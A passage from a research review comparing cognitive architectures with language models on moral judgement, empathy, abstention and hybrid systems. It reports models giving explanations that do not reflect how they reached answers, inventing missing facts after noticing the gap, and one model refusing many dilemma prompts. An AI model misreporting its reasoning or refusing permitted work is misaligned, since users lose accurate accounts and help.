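Here xᵢ is 1 if judgement i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and wᵢ is its weight. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if at least one of the two is removed. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and on its paraphrases have a weight of 3. All the rules, and Delphi's verdicts on the event's parts, have a weight of 1. The answer is the majority vote among the remaining judgements.

Suppose Delphi wrongly accepts "mass genocide for greater good", and four judgements of weight 1 conflict with that verdict:

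- Keeping everything scores 3 + 4 = 7.
- Dropping Delphi's verdict scores 4 + 4 = 8.
- Dropping the four objections scores 3 + 4 = 7.

The system drops the verdict, and the answer becomes negative. But if Delphi makes the same mistake on a paraphrase, there are two wrong verdicts and eight conflicts. Dropping both verdicts scores 4 + 8 = 12, while dropping the four objections scores 6 + 8 = 14, so the system keeps the mistake and discards the rules. With these weights, explicit principles can correct an isolated error much more easily than a consistent one, such as pervasive bias.

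The hybrid scored 3.7 points higher than Delphi on a set of difficult queries from the public demonstration and 2.0 points lower on the Norm Bank. The difficult set covered topics on which Delphi was known to do poorly, which favours any alternative. The hybrid's clearer benefit is that an engineer can see which judgements conflicted and which ones the system discarded. However, its rules rely on another trained model to infer an event's likely causes and effects. A program then searches these for signs of killing, pain or deception. The double-effect prover's builders had to supply such facts by hand, while here a neural network supplies them and may get them wrong.

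### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

Agreement with a crowd's moral verdicts is a poor measure of moral reasoning, because a system can match them without having any reasons for them. In the early 2000s, Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's moral discussion from a person's. A machine might fail by sounding better than a person, so they added a comparative version in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral.

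Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version of both with GPT-4. Sixty-eight students on an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Some acts were serious, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. The final sample of 286 American adults compared the answers on ten qualities without being told that a machine had written one in each pair. Only seven guessed that the source might not be human.

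Participants rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair than the student, and agreed with it more. The preference was consistent but modest. On a scale from −10 (always choosing GPT-4) to +10 (always choosing the student), the median for agreement was −2, equivalent to choosing GPT-4 six times out of ten. Participants saw no reliable difference in compassion.

After participants learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of them identified it correctly more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, although it had passed the comparative one. Most participants mentioned word choice and length as differences, and GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter longer.

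It is unclear what the preference measures. In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both condemn the robber and mention the harm to his victim and the drug habit the money would feed. GPT-4 calls the threat a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", while the student writes that the man hurt an innocent person. A reader who prefers GPT-4's version may be responding to its vocabulary, since the two positions are nearly the same. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the effect to style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style may have contributed, and suggest matching length more closely or having both sides respond without words, for instance with illustrations.

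### Models and an advice columnist

Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a more demanding opponent than students writing a few sentences for a survey. They chose Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language, which may explain part of the difference. In an earlier study by the same team, 501 American adults preferred GPT-3.5's moral explanations to those of other participants by a small margin.

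The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that an evaluator who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about at length. His objection seems right, because a good ethicist will sometimes tell people what they don't want to hear, and an average rating penalises this. GPT-4o may also have already seen Appiah's answers, since its training period overlapped with the publication of at least some of the columns.

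Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed both objections, at least in part. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's answers as an example of style. They had 18 experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi, rate the advice, as well as 100 people recruited online and 69 business students. None of the raters knew the source of the advice.

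Participants rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful when they judged each separately. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent among laypeople, 55.5 per cent among experts and 51.3 per cent among business students. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 of anywhere from about a third to three quarters. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes Marcus's suspicion that people who think harder about ethics would side with Appiah.

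These results are firm enough to conclude that models can write moral advice that people find useful. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may do better or worse. An advice column is also an unusual form of help. The person who wrote to Appiah did not rate the answers, and nobody checked how things went for those who took the advice.

### Knowing what someone feels

Tests of emotional intelligence avoid some of these problems because their answers are scored as correct or incorrect, so fluent prose does not raise the score. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for people.

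The human figure comes from the studies that first validated the tests, so the people and the models did not take them under the same conditions. The tests were also published before the models were trained, so some questions may have been in the training data. Schlegel and colleagues did a second experiment that makes pure memorisation less likely. They had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests, then gave the old and new versions to 467 people. They found only small differences between the versions in clarity, realism and other properties. People's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.46, so those who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with many exceptions. A model that had only memorised answers would have trouble writing usable questions, although it could still have based them closely on old ones.

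This is good evidence for the knowledge behind cognitive empathy. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) likewise report that language models can outperform people in judging social situations, a related skill. The tests do not measure affective empathy, and they give the test-taker a description of the situation. If Anna's colleague Ben hides his worry about the office closing, a model that could identify it from a written summary might miss it in a conversation.

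In other studies, people rate how empathetic a reply seems. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 participants one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's replies more empathetic, balanced and complete. Aharoni and colleagues, by contrast, found no advantage in compassion. The tasks probably account for the difference, since a reader's letter about a family quarrel invites more sympathy than a question about why robbery is wrong. Columnists also write partly to entertain other readers, so their sharper answers may seem cold beside ChatGPT's.

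### The effect of the label

All these raters judged replies without being told that a machine had written some of them. In ordinary use people generally know, and this changes their preferences. Meincke and colleagues assigned 642 people to three groups and gave each person five of the Appiah dilemmas:

| What participants saw | How often they chose AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
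| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Some of the rise from the first group to the second may be due to a change of question rather than to reading the advice, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group said whose advice they would rather receive, while the second said which of two texts was more useful. On four of the 20 dilemmas, AI did worse once people had read its advice. Those dilemmas were less emotional, and Appiah's advice on them gave clear instructions while GPT-4's was abstract.

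The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the seven-point difference between them isolates the effect of the label. The effect is fairly small for advice, because the strength of an argument about whether to confess an affair doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Empathy may be different. Rubin and colleagues (2025) studied how the label "AI" changes the value people place on an identical reply. The label can change what people infer about the reply's author, but not how accurately the reply describes their feelings. If Anna is grieving and a friend writes "I'm so sorry, this must be awful", part of the comfort is that the friend took the time and presumably feels something. The same sentence from a program lacks that, even if it is well phrased and correct. Anna isn't necessarily being irrational if she values the sentence less once she knows a program wrote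 it, though it would be harder to justify valuing mortgage advice less for the same reason.

### Predicting what people will do

Delphi predicts moral verdicts, while Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, predicts human behaviour more widely. They trained Centaur, a language model, on data from psychology experiments and compared it with cognitive models designed to explain one type of task.

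This comparison matters for architectures because the main argument for ACT-R has long been that it matches human behaviour. If a trained model predicts people's choices better than a hand-built one, the hand-built model has missed regularities in the data. But the two kinds of model have different purposes. ACT-R's equations explain why it sometimes retrieves the memory of the phone instead of the remote, and they imply that the error should become rarer if Anna has thought of the remote more recently. A trained model may predict the same error without explaining it, and researchers would have to vary its input to find out what the prediction depends on.

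A fair comparison would therefore include experiments unlike any in the training data, because a correct theory of memory should still predict their results, while a model that had learned patterns specific to familiar experiments might not.

### Understanding or persuasive writing

High ratings could come from moral understanding or from skill at writing, and the rating studies cannot separate the two. Terwiesch told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade you that their ethical advice is good.

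*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. When the researchers changed only the wording of a question, ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it. Its arguments were well phrased but fairly shallow, and its advice influenced what users thought. Raters who saw only one of those answers might have credited its author with a considered view. The 2023 study analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterwards what the advice had been and who had given it.

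Agreement with people doesn't prove that a model has good moral judgement, because a model can learn people's faults along with their judgement. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. If a study scored models by their agreement with people, this bias would raise their scores.

None of this shows that the models lack understanding, because people also mix sound judgement with rhetoric, and readers judge them by their prose too. The emotional intelligence tests are better evidence than the ratings because they don't score style, and the models did well on them. For ethics, researchers could test which facts a system identified and whether the right ones would change its verdict. Delphi's 259 situations were a step in that direction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in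 AI's moral advice* describes another useful design, in which four models and 285 Americans answered moral dilemmas, so the researchers could compare the answers directly instead of asking a third group which text it liked.

### Whether architectures owe the same test

Bickley and Torgler claim only that cognitive architectures can help people understand emotion and empathy. A model can do this without writing consoling text, as EMA arguably has, so there is no point in judging EMA by the standard of an advice columnist.

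The claim that architectures handle moral judgement or empathy better than trained models needs a comparison on the same material, and the existing evidence falls well short of that. Researchers tested EMA and MoralDM on small sets of cases that people had prepared for them, and Delphi on tens of thousands of ordinary phrases. Delphi made some serious mistakes, but it attempted a task that neither EMA nor MoralDM could begin without help.

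The rating studies would be an unfair way to compare a cognitive architecture with a language model, because an architecture that writes poorly would lose however well it reasoned. If a language model wrote up the architecture's conclusions, raters might reward the language model's writing. Researchers could instead give both systems the same story, without preparing it for either, and have each return a verdict and a list of the facts it relied on. One editor could rewrite both lists in the same plain style, and people with relevant experience could then judge them without knowing which system produced which.

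*An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* puts GPT-3.5 inside an architecture based on appraisal theory. The researchers tested three arrangements on questions about which emotion a situation would produce: GPT-3.5 alone, GPT-3.5 with its earlier answers in view, and GPT-3.5 instructed to appraise the situation before answering. Performance depended on the arrangement. GPT-3.5 supplied all the knowledge about people, so the experiment can't show how an architecture would perform without a language model, but it does show that researchers can test a theory of emotion on the same questions as a trained model.

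## Tests that change the wording, the facts or the sources

Experimenters can change one thing in a problem, such as removing a fact or rewording the question, keep the rest the same and compare the system's answers. This shows how the change affects the answers, which a benchmark score doesn't. Because the experimenters know exactly what they changed, such comparisons are the most direct way to test Bickley and Torgler's claim about incomplete and inconsistent information.

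### A dose without a weight

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after a vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer is 50 mg for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 mg for a 30-kilogram one, but the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. A model should abstain, which here covers any response short of a definite answer, such as asking for the weight or saying that the dose depends on it.

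Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail or rest on a false assumption. Others have no known answer, depend on opinion, or ask about things that may have changed since the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers copied ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. They also included answerable questions to catch models that abstain too readily.

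The study covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models declined to answer almost every time they should have on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never did so on a medical set. Size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as with 405 billion.

Training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two models with this training abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models their developers had started from, even in mathematics. When the researchers let one of them write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed level or declined. They suspect the training reward is the cause, since a model gains nothing by declining to answer if it is rewarded only for correct final answers.

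Another language model classified the responses as abstentions or answers, and it agreed with human annotators only 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. A prompt that described when to abstain made models abstain more often without causing many needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying reasoning, but the prompt would still help the dog owner.

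Soar has a structural safeguard when the dog's weight is missing. A rule that multiplies 5 mg by the weight has the weight among its conditions, so it can't fire without it. If no other rule applies, Soar reaches an impasse, and its programmer can have it ask the owner. But Soar still needs a translator to put the owner's message into working memory, and one that added "about 30 kg, since she is a Labrador" would defeat the safeguard.

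### Mentioning the gap and answering anyway

Language models often detect that a question is missing information but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect it.

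*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures detection and abstention separately. For example, if a model's reasoning mentions the missing fact in 80 out of 100 unanswerable problems, its detection rate is 80 per cent. If the model abstains in 40 of those 80, its rate of abstention after detection is 50 per cent. More knowledge about the world would do little to raise the second rate.

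*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared 83 people with open reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. All the models abstained less reliably than the people did. The models' reasoning typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter and then carried on, sometimes with a made-up but plausible number. The instruction-following versions of these models were generally better at abstaining than at answering.

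The people had an easier task than the models. The researchers showed them examples of both kinds of question and asked them whether each new one was answerable. The models had to write a free answer, although their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. People also made mistakes. Some might, for instance, name their own country's leader when asked who the prime minister is.

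To improve the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave each response the reward

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions the gap. Suppose a model mentions it in sentence 10:

- If it stops after 12 sentences and abstains, r = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.92.
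- If it writes 40 sentences and then abstains, r = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625.
- If it writes 40 sentences and then guesses, r = 0.5 + 0 − 0.375 = 0.125.

A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models mostly shortened their reasoning instead. In four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, and accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 3 points.

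### More useful than "I don't know"

When a fact is missing, a model can often do better than simply refuse to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a reward of 1 for asking for the fact, 0.6 for giving a formula that contains the unknown, and 0.3 for declining to answer. The reward is −0.3 for stating an assumption and answering anyway, and −1 for silently inventing the fact. This order is debatable, because a formula such as "Give 5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" lets the owner work out the dog's dose herself, which may help her more than a question would.

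The researchers altered ordinary problems so that a premise was missing or contradicted another, and had people check 274 of the altered problems for use as a test. The table shows how different kinds of training affected Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Training | Missing-premise score | School mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 83.7 |
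| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9 |
| Reward for correct answers and for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 |
| Reward for asking, giving a formula or declining | 51.7 | 91.5 |

Targeted training clearly changes the behaviour, with some loss of performance in mathematics. But the result in the last row is partly due to the marking because, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, they used the same five categories for the reward and the test.

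The damage from answer-only training also depends on how responses are scored. When Tong and colleagues counted only plain abstention on two other sets of unanswerable problems, answer-only training slightly improved Qwen3-8B's score, from 72.6 to 74.1 on one set and from 45.8 to 52.1 on the other. This improvement fits poorly with the decline Kirichenko and colleagues found. It may mean that this training mainly suppresses the more helpful responses, at least in some models.

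How readily a model should abstain depends on the stakes. *AbstentionBench* labels each question as answerable or unanswerable, and *EARS* (2026) notes that such benchmarks usually judge answerability within a fixed task. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that receives a sentence stating the value of an abstention, from 0.2 to 0.8. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the model scores best by abstaining when its chance of being right is below that value. At 0.8 it should withhold an answer that has a 70 per cent chance of being right, which is sensible for a drug dose but too cautious for a quiz question.

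The models in *AbstentionBench* are now out of date, and the retraining experiments by Tsvilodub, Tong and their colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters. These results show that the fault exists and that training can reduce it, but not how often the leading models of late 2026 would guess the dog's weight.

### When the facts disagree

A question based on a false statement contradicts something the model may have learned in training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often answered such questions as if the statement were true. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, which they rated the best overall, had trouble with false premises.

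One of the datasets also asks about facts that have changed since training ended. Models that were more accurate on its answerable questions tended to abstain less on questions about the changed facts, possibly because a model with more knowledge also has more outdated knowledge to draw on.

Tong and colleagues report that several models did better on problems with a missing number than on problems where a condition had been altered so that they no longer made sense. This is unsurprising, because a missing number leaves an obvious gap in the calculation, while every step can still look normal after a condition is altered.

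Abstaining is only part of the right response to a contradiction. Suppose a clinic's website lists Saturday hours, but a newer notice says the clinic is closed on Saturdays. A good assistant should tell the patient that the two sources conflict and that the newer one is probably right. On a test that scores only abstention, a model that just reports the conflict would do at least as well as one that also compares the dates.

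The right remedy also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. If the patient's question is ambiguous, the assistant should ask what she means. If a fact is missing, it should look it up, and if two sources disagree, it should weigh them. *EARS* reports that language models tested on a benchmark called ConfuseBench had trouble identifying which kind of uncertainty they faced.

Explicit systems such as Dung's method and NARS are more dependable once the conflict is in formal terms. But neither would infer from two web pages that one notice supersedes the other. Somebody has to supply that relation, or write a rule that favors recent sources and handle the cases where the older source is right.

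### Exceptions and irrelevant additions

To test defeasible reasoning, the experimenter adds a fact and checks whether the system withdraws the right conclusion. In the story about Jack, the system should withdraw the conclusion that the remote is in the kitchen if the added fact is that Jack put the remote down before leaving the lounge, but should keep that conclusion if the added fact is that he hummed on the way.

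A test needs to include story changes that should leave the answer the same, such as a character humming, as well as exceptions that should change it, such as a character putting an object down. Otherwise, a system could get full marks by changing its answer every time the story changed. The event calculus passes both parts, provided someone has described the effects of humming and of putting an object down.

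Delphi did well at changing its judgment when an added detail mattered, as with killing a bear to save a child, but that is weaker evidence of whether its judgment stays the same when an added detail shouldn't matter. Later experiments on moral consistency come closer to testing this, because they reword the question without changing the situation.

### One dilemma, three versions

For *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum wrote four moral scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts that focus on duty, three on consequences and three on character. They gave all 36 prompts to three small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini and human annotators translated the responses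 into logic. The researchers compared each response with the other two that the same model gave for the same scenario and ethical focus.

They report contradictions in up to 78 per cent of cases. The 78 per cent comes from prompts about duty in the dementia scenario, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Adding up their results for every scenario and outlook gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18 per cent. Nine of these conflicts came from prompts about duty, seven from prompts about consequences and three from prompts about character.

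Even 18 per cent may be too high, since the prompts differ in more than style. One includes the argument that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another includes the argument that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with the question, "Is this morally correct?" A model whose answer shifts towards whichever argument it has just received is suggestible, which is a fault in an adviser but a different one from sensitivity to wording.

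The translation into logic is also questionable. In the main example, Llama wrote in one response that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count these as a conflict because they don't mean the same thing, but both can be true. Explicit systems often fail at translating language into logic, as Arpit Sharma's program for pronouns did.

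The choice of question can also make a model contradict itself. Suppose someone asks a model whether Anna should reveal a colleague's secret, and later whether she should keep it. A model biased towards inaction would answer "no" and then "yes", which is consistent. A model biased towards the word "no" would reject both options. An experimenter who asks only the first question can't tell these biases apart. Listing the possible actions in random order avoids the problem.

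### Changing the moral priorities

The benchmark in *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) has 90 dilemmas, including trolley problems, medical choices and conflicts between people, animals and robots. The researchers tested ten open models with roughly 4 to 26 billion parameters each, first without guidance and then with a ranked list of moral rules. One list ranks minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another ranks avoiding direct physical harm to a human above minimising the total number of humans harmed.

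The scoring gives each rule more weight than all the lower ones together. In the simplest version, three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A model that always obeys the top and bottom rules but never the middle one scores (4 + 1)/7, or 0.71. A model can therefore get a fairly high score while completely ignoring one of the rules.

Without guidance, nine of the ten models behaved most like someone who puts avoiding direct harm first. The researchers then told the models to minimise total harm. When this meant diverting a trolley from five people to one, every model pulled the lever in more than 90 per cent of runs. When it meant pushing a man in front of the trolley, nine of the ten usually did nothing, although the instruction and the numbers were the same. The models almost never complied when it meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a patient for his organs.

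This may not be a defect. Most people would not want hospital software to recommend killing a patient because of a line in its prompt, and Singh and colleagues say they don't support letting users override safety behaviour. A rule-based program would be more predictable because it would follow the ranking every time, even if the ranking were terrible.

Singh and colleagues also sorted the results by whether each model chose the best action under the given ranking. Instructions turned a wrong choice into a right one in 47 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 14.0 to 27.4 per cent, the choice was wrong both with and without instructions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall scores, which rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. If about half the choices went from wrong to right, most of the corrections must have involved low-priority rules, or the two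 measures assess rather different things.

Refusing to choose counts as letting events take their course. GPT-OSS-20B refused 19.0 per cent of all prompts and 28.9 per cent of the medical ones, while the other nine models each refused less than 2.6 per cent. Singh and colleagues connect this to omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act more leniently than an equally harmful act. They cite Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who in 2025 reported a strong omission bias in language models and evidence that training a model as a chatbot can cause it.

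People also treat acts and omissions differently, and they distinguish between pulling a lever and pushing a man. This similarity is a fair reply to the claim that these patterns prove models lack moral understanding. It is a weaker defence of a system that an institution has told to apply particular priorities, because a hospital that adopts a triage policy expects its human staff to follow it too. It is unknown how far the results apply to larger models, and Singh and colleagues say that frontier models may behave differently.

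### Reasons given and reasons used

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined whether the moral reasons models give fit their choices. They gave six well-known dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Other language models graded the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86 per cent of the responses were in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent of people. The wording of the prompt did not significantly affect which stage the responses were assigned.

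The models' reasons tended to match their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. This mismatch was smallest in large models with extra training in reasoning.

However, the idea of a lower-stage choice is doubtful because Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their decisions. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his wife, and a person at any stage may think he should or shouldn't. A mismatch on this measure is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. Kasat and colleagues also concede that the grading models may give lofty language higher scores because their own training encouraged it.

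In a clearer case from *CORDA*, Singh and colleagues told Command-R 7B to put minimising harm to humans first and harm to robots second. In a fire scenario, the model chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. Its output justified this by citing the priority of human life and the robots' potential to help rescue people in the future, although the stated priority alone would suggest the opposite choice.

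A model can also give a reason that fits its choice perfectly but did not produce it. Experimenters can check for this by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation never mentions it, the explanation has left out a cause. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of such unfaithful explanations, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Both models are now old, but fluency does not guarantee that a newer model's explanation is faithful.

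A symbolic system's trace avoids this problem, but a patient who wants to know why a program shared her records won't read a hundred-step Cyc argument, so she needs a summary. If a language model writes the summary, it may leave out the step that mattered, although an expert can still compare it with the full trace.

Researchers can also study a language model's internal activity instead of relying on its written answers. They give the model pairs of similar questions, one it should answer and one it shouldn't, and look for a consistent difference in that activity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method for ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and unsafe requests, and tests the differences it finds on 128 new pairs of each kind.

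Finding a pattern shows only that the information is present in the model. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the answer changes. Even a successful experiment usually identifies a single property, such as whether a question is answerable. If a model advises Anna to break her promise, researchers would have to identify far more than one pattern to tell her which facts it relied on and how it weighed them.

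## Experiments that combine the two kinds of system

Explicit systems usually need a person to translate a story before they can reason about it. Language models read the story easily, but often answer even when they lack a fact they need. Researchers have tried to combine the strengths of both, mostly in three ways. A language model can supply knowledge to a cognitive architecture, which checks it and decides what to do. It can translate text into logic for a separate program to reason with. It can also do the reasoning itself, within a memory and control structure designed by people.

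If a combined system beats a language model working alone, the architecture may be the reason, but two other explanations are also likely. Combined systems tend to call the model more often, and extra attempts improve results by themselves. If a model gives a usable suggestion half the time, five independent suggestions will include at least one usable one 97 per cent of the time. Builders also tune their own system's prompts and rules to the task, often more carefully than they tune the system they compare it with. An ablation can rule out these explanations only if the version without the architecture gets as many calls and as much tuning.

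### A Soar agent that checks what a model suggests

In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2023), Kirk, Wray and colleagues had a Soar agent learn new tasks by prompting a language model. The agent collects several replies, checks each against its own situation, repairs those that don't fit, and selects one. Suppose it has to put away a mug and the model suggests the dishwasher. If the agent's memory of the kitchen contains no dishwasher, it can reject the suggestion or prompt the model for another.

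The agent completed 77 to 94 per cent of its tasks without human oversight, and all of them with it. The oversight was light, since the person mostly confirmed or rejected suggestions the agent had already checked. Some human help may be unavoidable, because Soar can check whether a robot is able to put a mug in the fridge but not whether the householder wants it there.

These figures don't show how much Soar's analysis contributed, because the agent also benefited from having many replies to choose from. A fair comparison would let the language model pick the best from the same number of replies. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Soar agent that controlled a simulated office robot and learned from human instruction, its own search and its experience of the environment. Measuring each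 source's contribution would require even more comparisons, because an experimenter would have to remove each source in turn.

Besides task knowledge, an agent in an ordinary kitchen needs to work out what people are referring to when they say "the third drawer down", or "the knife" for the one used a moment ago. A language model can interpret the words, but the information about the drawers and recent steps is in Soar's memory. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025), which gives these examples, proposes a robot chef that uses both. Lindes and Skiker tried out parts of the idea with ChatGPT, but acknowledge that their group had done little to connect a language model to the Soar agent itself.

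### Models that write Soar's rules

A language model can also do some of the programming. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024), in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, used one to turn a problem described in English into a semi-formal specification for an existing reasoning system. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, had models write complete Soar rules.

NL2GenSym uses water-jug puzzles. In the classic one, someone has to measure exactly 1 litre using a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. She fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the small jug again and tops up the large one, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. A language model receives the puzzle in English, along with extracts from Soar's documentation and some example rules. It writes a set of rules, and Soar runs them. A model acting as critic then reads the record of the run and suggests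 improvements. The cycle repeats, with the best rules so far used as examples in the next round.

The table shows how many of 100 puzzles each method solved. Hard puzzles need more than ten of Soar's decision cycles even when solved perfectly.

| Method | Easy and medium (50) | Hard (30) | Three jugs (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 50 | 14 | 20 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one example | 38 | 6 | 11 | 55 |
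| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 23 | 16 | 86 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen | 47 | 26 | 18 | 91 |

Without any example, the models solved none. NL2GenSym's advantage over the hand-written rules came entirely from the hard puzzles. On the other 70, the hand-written rules never failed, while NL2GenSym failed five to seven times.

The hand-written rules were also a weak baseline. Yuan and colleagues describe them as basic and unoptimised. The rules took 27,019 cycles on average to solve a puzzle, compared with 14 to 16 for NL2GenSym's rules and about eight for a perfect solution. A run counted as a failure after 500,000 cycles. For jugs of 7 and 9 litres, for instance, a model wrote rules that reject moves back to an earlier combination of water levels and prefer any move that reaches the target at once. That is a sensible strategy, and nobody had written it for this puzzle. But two such jugs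 allow at most 8 × 10 = 80 combinations of whole litres, which a textbook search program could check instantly. Comparing the model's rules with an expert's, or with Soar's own ability to look ahead at an impasse and store the solution, would better test what the language model adds.

When Yuan and colleagues ran ablations, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points without the critic, 17 without the Soar documentation and 14 without the growing store of examples. In each case, the average number of cycles rose to thousands of times the minimum. All three parts seem to matter, at least for these puzzles.

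The ablations do not show how much the extra attempts contributed. The rules for the 7- and 9-litre jugs came from the seventeenth round. If Gemini's 55 per cent success rate applied independently to each attempt, three attempts would solve 91 per cent of the puzzles. The true figure would be lower because attempts at the same puzzle are not independent, but Yuan and colleagues describe no comparison that gives the plain model as many attempts. The lack of such a comparison also weakens their conclusion that a good design can matter more than a model's size. Gemini Flash beat the larger Gemini Pro, but it had the documentation, the critic and many more attempts.

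Similar questions apply to ACT-R. Fan and Lan list LLM-ACTR among the few systems that explicitly connect a language model to an older architecture. An experimenter could test whether ACT-R is responsible for any improvement in such a system by scrambling what ACT-R supplies and leaving everything else unchanged.

### From sentences to a logic program

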